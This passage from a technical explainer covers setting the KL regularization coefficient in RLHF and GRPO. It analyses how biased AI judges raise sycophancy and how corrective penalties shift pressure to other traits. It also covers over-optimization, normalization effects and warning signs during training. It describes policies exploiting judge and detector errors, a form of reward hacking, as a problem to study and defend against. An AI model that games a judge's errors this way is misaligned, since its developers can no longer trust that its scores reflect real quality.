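new odds = old odds × (m₁/m₀) · exp(−λ/β)

The trait stays at its original frequency if the last two factors cancel. Where training would otherwise make the trait more common, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is therefore

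λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the trait doesn't become more common, and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies in which the trait is no more common than before, the corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum. This is because a penalty, like a bonus, doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group.

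In the running example, the penalty λ equals the bonus, 0.1, at every β. If the judge's frozen errors also have a standard deviation of 0.25 for agreeing responses and 0.20 for the others, the penalty has to be 0.21 at β = 0.1.

A penalty can prevent an increase in a trait without removing the judge's bias. In the earlier case where agreeing responses are worse by 0.15 points, training reduces agreement despite the bonus, so the formula gives a penalty of zero, although an unbiased judge would have reduced agreement further. If a trait really improves responses, the formula would block a justified increase. Subtracting the measured bonus b avoids both problems, but it requires matched pairs.

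The penalty also depends on the detector. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activations as the detector, and warn that the policy may exploit its mistakes. Suppose the detector misses 20% of agreeing responses and λ is 0.1. The missed responses keep the full bonus, so agreement rises from 10% to 13% at β = 0.1 and to 57% at β = 0.025. At β = 0.025, the detector misses 93% of the agreeing responses.

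A separate penalty for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement constant. They did not train a model with either penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling.

### Pressure on correlated traits

Lamparth and colleagues object that penalizing one trait can shift optimization to another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.02, and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions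 did not change. The penalty caused the changes in confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, since both stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without it.

Shorter answers leave less room for expressing doubt, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. If long responses express doubt more often, a length penalty makes doubt rarer even when the judge neither rewards nor penalizes it, just as the bonus for agreement made opening praise more common.

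The experiment doesn't test the smallest penalty, because Lamparth and colleagues chose the coefficients instead of estimating them from the bias. Liu and colleagues had a better result with a length penalty. Average response length fell from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But their test used an AI judge and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which favours short ones.

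In the sycophancy example, agreement is also correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses to people who described disputes in which other readers had blamed them. Responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore make agreement more common, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their GRPO runs.

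Checking the corrected scores on a fixed set of responses can't rule out these effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four reference policies that share the same reward, correction and test responses. Every possible score on the test set is identical for all four policies, even with true quality known. Yet the correction succeeds for one policy, shifts the bias for another, lowers quality for a third, and both improves quality and shifts the bias for the fourth.

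They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias, which reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, where reward differences affect selection, four of the five reward models now gave shorter responses higher rewards. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had been in.

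Their alternative is to optimize against the judge with and without the correction, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and to compare the resulting policies. The comparison should measure true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and it should use two reference policies from different model families. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had all of this evidence. Even a full comparison can rule out a shift only to the traits it measures.

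## Setting the regularization coefficient

Training amplifies any bonus for a trait that the remedies leave in the judge's scores, and β determines by how much. A developer who sets a limit on how common the trait can become can therefore calculate the smallest acceptable β.

### From a tolerated shift to a coefficient

A bonus b multiplies the trait's odds by exp(b/β). If the developer allows the odds to grow by a factor of at most R, then exp(b/β) can't exceed R, and taking logarithms gives

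β ≥ b / log R

Suppose the developer in the Great Wall example accepts a rise in agreement from 10% to 15%. The odds then go from 0.111 to 0.176, so R is 1.59 and log R is 0.46. With b = 0.1, β has to be at least 0.22.

A larger β also reduces the improvement in quality, which is σ_V²/β for bell-shaped scores.

| Highest acceptable share of agreeing responses | Smallest β | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|
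| 12% | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 23% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Substituting the smallest β into the formula for the gain removes β altogether:

quality gain = (σ_V² / b) · log R

Changing β selects a different row of the table, but only a smaller bonus b improves the tradeoff between gain and agreement. Halving b to 0.05 would allow a gain of 0.37 points with agreement still at 15%.

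Because b is an estimate, a cautious developer would use the upper end of its confidence interval. With 63 matched pairs, the upper end is 0.17, which requires a β of 0.37 and leaves a gain of 0.11 points. With 770 pairs, it is 0.12, so β can fall to 0.26 and the gain rises to 0.15 points. Training in several rounds, with a new reference policy each time, multiplies the smallest allowable β by the number of rounds.

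A developer who needs a certain improvement also has an upper limit on β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the β that produces a chosen accuracy μ under an accurate pass/fail judge, when a share q of the reference policy's responses is correct:

β = 1 / (log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − q) / q))

A target accuracy of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Because the same β gives different results with different reference policies, Dymetman recommends choosing the target accuracy and calculating β from it. A batch of responses from the reference policy is enough to estimate q, the probability that it is right.

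The two limits can conflict. Suppose the judge also gives a bonus of 0.1 for a trait unrelated to correctness, and the trait's frequency may again rise only from 10% to 15%. If q is 10%, any β between 0.22 and 0.23 satisfies both limits. If q is 5%, meeting the accuracy target requires a β of 0.19 or less, so no value satisfies both. The developer then has to accept lower accuracy, accept more of the trait, or reduce the bonus.

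### What a larger β can't correct

β divides every difference in score, whether or not the better-scoring response deserves it. Take a correcting response that is better than an agreeing one by d. Training changes the odds of the agreeing response against the correcting one by a factor of

exp((b − d) / β)

With b = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the factor is 1.65 at β = 0.1, 1.28 at β = 0.2 and 1.05 at β = 1. It approaches 1 as β grows but never falls below it, because β limits how far the policy moves and the sign of b − d determines the direction. For training to favour the better response, the developer has to bring the bonus below 0.05, whatever the value of β.

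Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO with a pass/fail judge. If the judge is worse than chance (J below zero), the share of wrong responses settles above the reference policy's at every β. The share stays close to the reference policy's when the KL penalty is strong and approaches 100% when the penalty is very weak.

### Why a published β means little alone

β only has meaning relative to the scale of the scores, so a β of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 22 on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers can compare β across judges by dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt. This ratio is 0.76 in the running example.

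GRPO usually makes this conversion itself by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation σ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the effective coefficient is then β·σ. Scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.28, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.028. If σ stayed the same, agreement would rise to 79% instead of 23%.

σ changes during training. For pass/fail scores, σ is 0.50 when half of the responses pass and 0.14 when 98% do, so the penalty weakens as the policy's scores become more uniform. Noise raises σ and strengthens the penalty.

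Normalization can also magnify a tiny bias. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good and the judge makes no random errors. The scores then vary only because of the bonus, and their standard deviation is b · √(p(1 − p)), or 0.3·b when 10% of responses have the trait. Dividing the scores by this standard deviation makes the gap between responses with and without the trait 3.3, whether b was 0.1 or 0.001.

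*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) proposes estimating each reward type's mean and standard deviation once and keeping them fixed, because they fluctuate early in training. The method puts pass/fail rubric scores and reward-model scores on a common scale before adding them. However, the effective regularization coefficient still varies if GRPO then divides the total by each group's standard deviation.

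Training programs can also differ in whether they sum or average the KL penalty over tokens. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the KL divergence for a whole response adds up over tokens. If a program averages the penalty over 200 tokens but applies the score to the whole response, a nominal β of 0.22 acts like 0.0011. If it divides both terms by 200, the effective β is still 0.22.

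Reported divergences can be ambiguous for the same reason. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* defines entropy and KL divergence for whole responses. For Llama-2-7B trained at β = 0.1, it lists an entropy of 0.92, a divergence of 0.05 and an average length of 131. An entropy of 0.92 nats is far too low for whole responses of that length, so the entropy and divergence are probably per-token averages. The divergence per response would then be about 6.6 nats.

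### Values in recent training runs

In research runs from 2025 and 2026, the choice of β varied roughly with the kind of judge. Rad and colleagues set β to zero for programming tasks, and Zhu and Kang used no penalty for mathematics. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* used 0.2 with AI judges of trivia answers, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 with a learned reward model. The models in these runs had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the runs don't establish a standard for larger models. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, the large models that Lambert mentions, were trained without the penalty.

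A positive β doesn't guarantee that the KL penalty is what limits the policy's shift. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the largest length penalty was 0.08 points per token. Taken literally, the tilt formula at β = 0.02 multiplies a response's probability by exp(0.08/0.02), or about 55, for each token by which it is shorter. The optimal policy would probably give extremely short answers, yet average length fell by only a sixth in 600 updates. The number of updates probably limited the change more than β did.

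### A fixed β or a fixed KL target

A fixed β and a fixed KL target respond differently to noise, so the choice between them matters when a developer changes judges. The table compares them in the running example, with frozen noise.

| Standard deviation of noise | KL at β = 0.1 (nats) | Quality gain at β = 0.1 | Agreement at β = 0.1 | β at 4 nats | Quality gain at 4 nats | Agreement at 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
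| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.57 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 17% |

Judge noise increases divergence without changing quality or agreement when β is fixed, but it reduces both when the KL target is fixed. A fixed β on an unnormalized score is therefore the simpler way to limit a known trait. A developer who switches to a less noisy judge and keeps the same KL target should expect more sycophancy and check whether it is still acceptable.

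A KL target protects more broadly against unfamiliar text, where nobody has measured the judge's errors. Choosing the target is harder, and the evidence comes mainly from two studies.

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in 2022 by training a model with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model, using a larger reward model's scores as true quality. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably improve true quality. It only made quality level off earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

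The theory predicts the higher score, because the tilted optimum has the highest expected score of any policy with the same KL divergence. If the reward model's errors had been independent noise with the same variance as quality, about half of the extra score would have been real improvement. Either most of the extra score was error, or the improvement was too small to detect.

Aouad and colleagues returned to the question of over-optimization in 2026 with larger models. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples instead of reinforcement learning, so they did not retest the finding about the penalty. Their contribution is to relate the KL target to the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, they prove that

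quality gain ≤ σ_V · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

where a is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the prediction, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

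The rule applies to random error. The theory assumes that labels depend only on true quality and chance. A biased judge would also add its bonus to the labels, and the reward model would learn that bonus more precisely from more comparisons. So more data can justify a higher KL target without lowering the smallest β that keeps a trait within its limit.

### Training without a penalty

At β = 0, the exp(b/β) rule gives no finite value. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* shows that the optimal policy then produces only the highest-scoring response. If 51% of people prefer one answer to another, and the reward model reflects this accurately, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer every time. Similarly, if two responses are equally good, a bonus of any size for one of them makes the optimal policy choose it every time.

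Real runs stop well before this point, so the number of updates takes over the role of β. In an idealized update, each response's probability is multiplied by exp(η·S) and renormalized, where η is the step size. After T updates with unchanged scores, the policy is

π_T(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η · T · S(y)) / Z

This is the tilted optimum with β = 1/(η·T). The limit on the trait becomes a limit on the length of the run:

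T ≤ log R / (η · b)

With η = 0.01 and b = 0.1, agreement rises from 10% to 15% after about 460 updates and to 22% after about 920.

A neural network doesn't follow this formula exactly, but a developer can estimate the rate from an early checkpoint. If agreement rises from 10% to 11% in the first 100 updates, its log-odds have grown by 0.106. At that rate, agreement reaches 15% after about 430 updates. It may reach 15% sooner, because policy-gradient updates change the log-odds faster as agreement approaches 50%.

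Clipping limits the size of each update but not the total change over many updates. If a token's probability can rise by 20% per update, 13 updates can increase it more than tenfold. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping barely changes the average course of training when updates are small. But Gao and colleagues found that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

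Dropping the KL penalty has an advantage when a checker is better than chance and its errors are random, because in Rad and colleagues' model a penalty keeps accuracy below 100%. Dropping it is riskier with an AI judge whose errors the policy can learn to trigger, because training keeps pushing the policy towards the trait that triggers them for as long as the run lasts.

### Small β and loss of diversity

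A very small β can also make a policy's responses less varied. With a pass/fail judge, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same average score, whether it gives one answer or thousands. Among these policies, the KL penalty is lowest for the one that keeps correct answers in their original proportions, and the tilted optimum approaches this policy as β approaches zero.

Dymetman argues that a real model may be unable to represent that policy. Training then compares the policies that the model can represent, and prefers the more accurate of two policies if

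difference in accuracy > β · difference in KL divergence

As β shrinks, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. Producing one memorized answer is an easy way to be accurate, so the policy tends to concentrate on a few answers.

A toy experiment illustrates the effect. A model generates sequences of three symbols from a set of three, and the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match are correct. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Other settings of the same model stayed much closer to the original proportions but were less accurate. Dymetman describes the effect on real language models as a qualitative prediction because the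 argument does not formally guarantee it.

If a policy collapses onto one answer to a prompt, every trait of that answer appears in 100% of its responses to that prompt, even without a bonus. A small directional error can determine which answer that is. The exp(b/β) rule can therefore understate the shift at small β, which is a reason to set β above the calculated minimum.

### Warning signs during a run

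A trait that grows steadily more common is the clearest sign of a directional error, unless the trait also improves responses. The developer can plot the trait's log-odds at regular checkpoints. With a fixed β and unnormalized scores, the curve should level off about b/β above its starting point. If it keeps climbing past that level, the bonus b is larger than the developer measured or the penalty is weaker than intended. With β at zero, there is no penalty to make the curve level off. Reliably distinguishing a trait frequency of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 responses at each checkpoint.

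The other sign is a judge score that rises while independently checked quality does not. It is normal for quality to improve less than the score because of noise. In the running example, noise alone should make quality improve about half as much, so a 0.2-point rise in the score should bring a real improvement of 0.1 points. About 63 accurately graded responses per checkpoint are enough to detect a change of that size. If quality stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting an error that the audit missed.

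The quality check needs human graders, an answer key or a judge with different biases. It should also cover traits the developer did not try to change, since Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty worked as intended but the model became overconfident. When either sign appears, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and measure the bonus again on the policy's current responses. Raising β will slow the shift, but if the judge now scores worse responses higher, only correcting its scores will reverse the shift.
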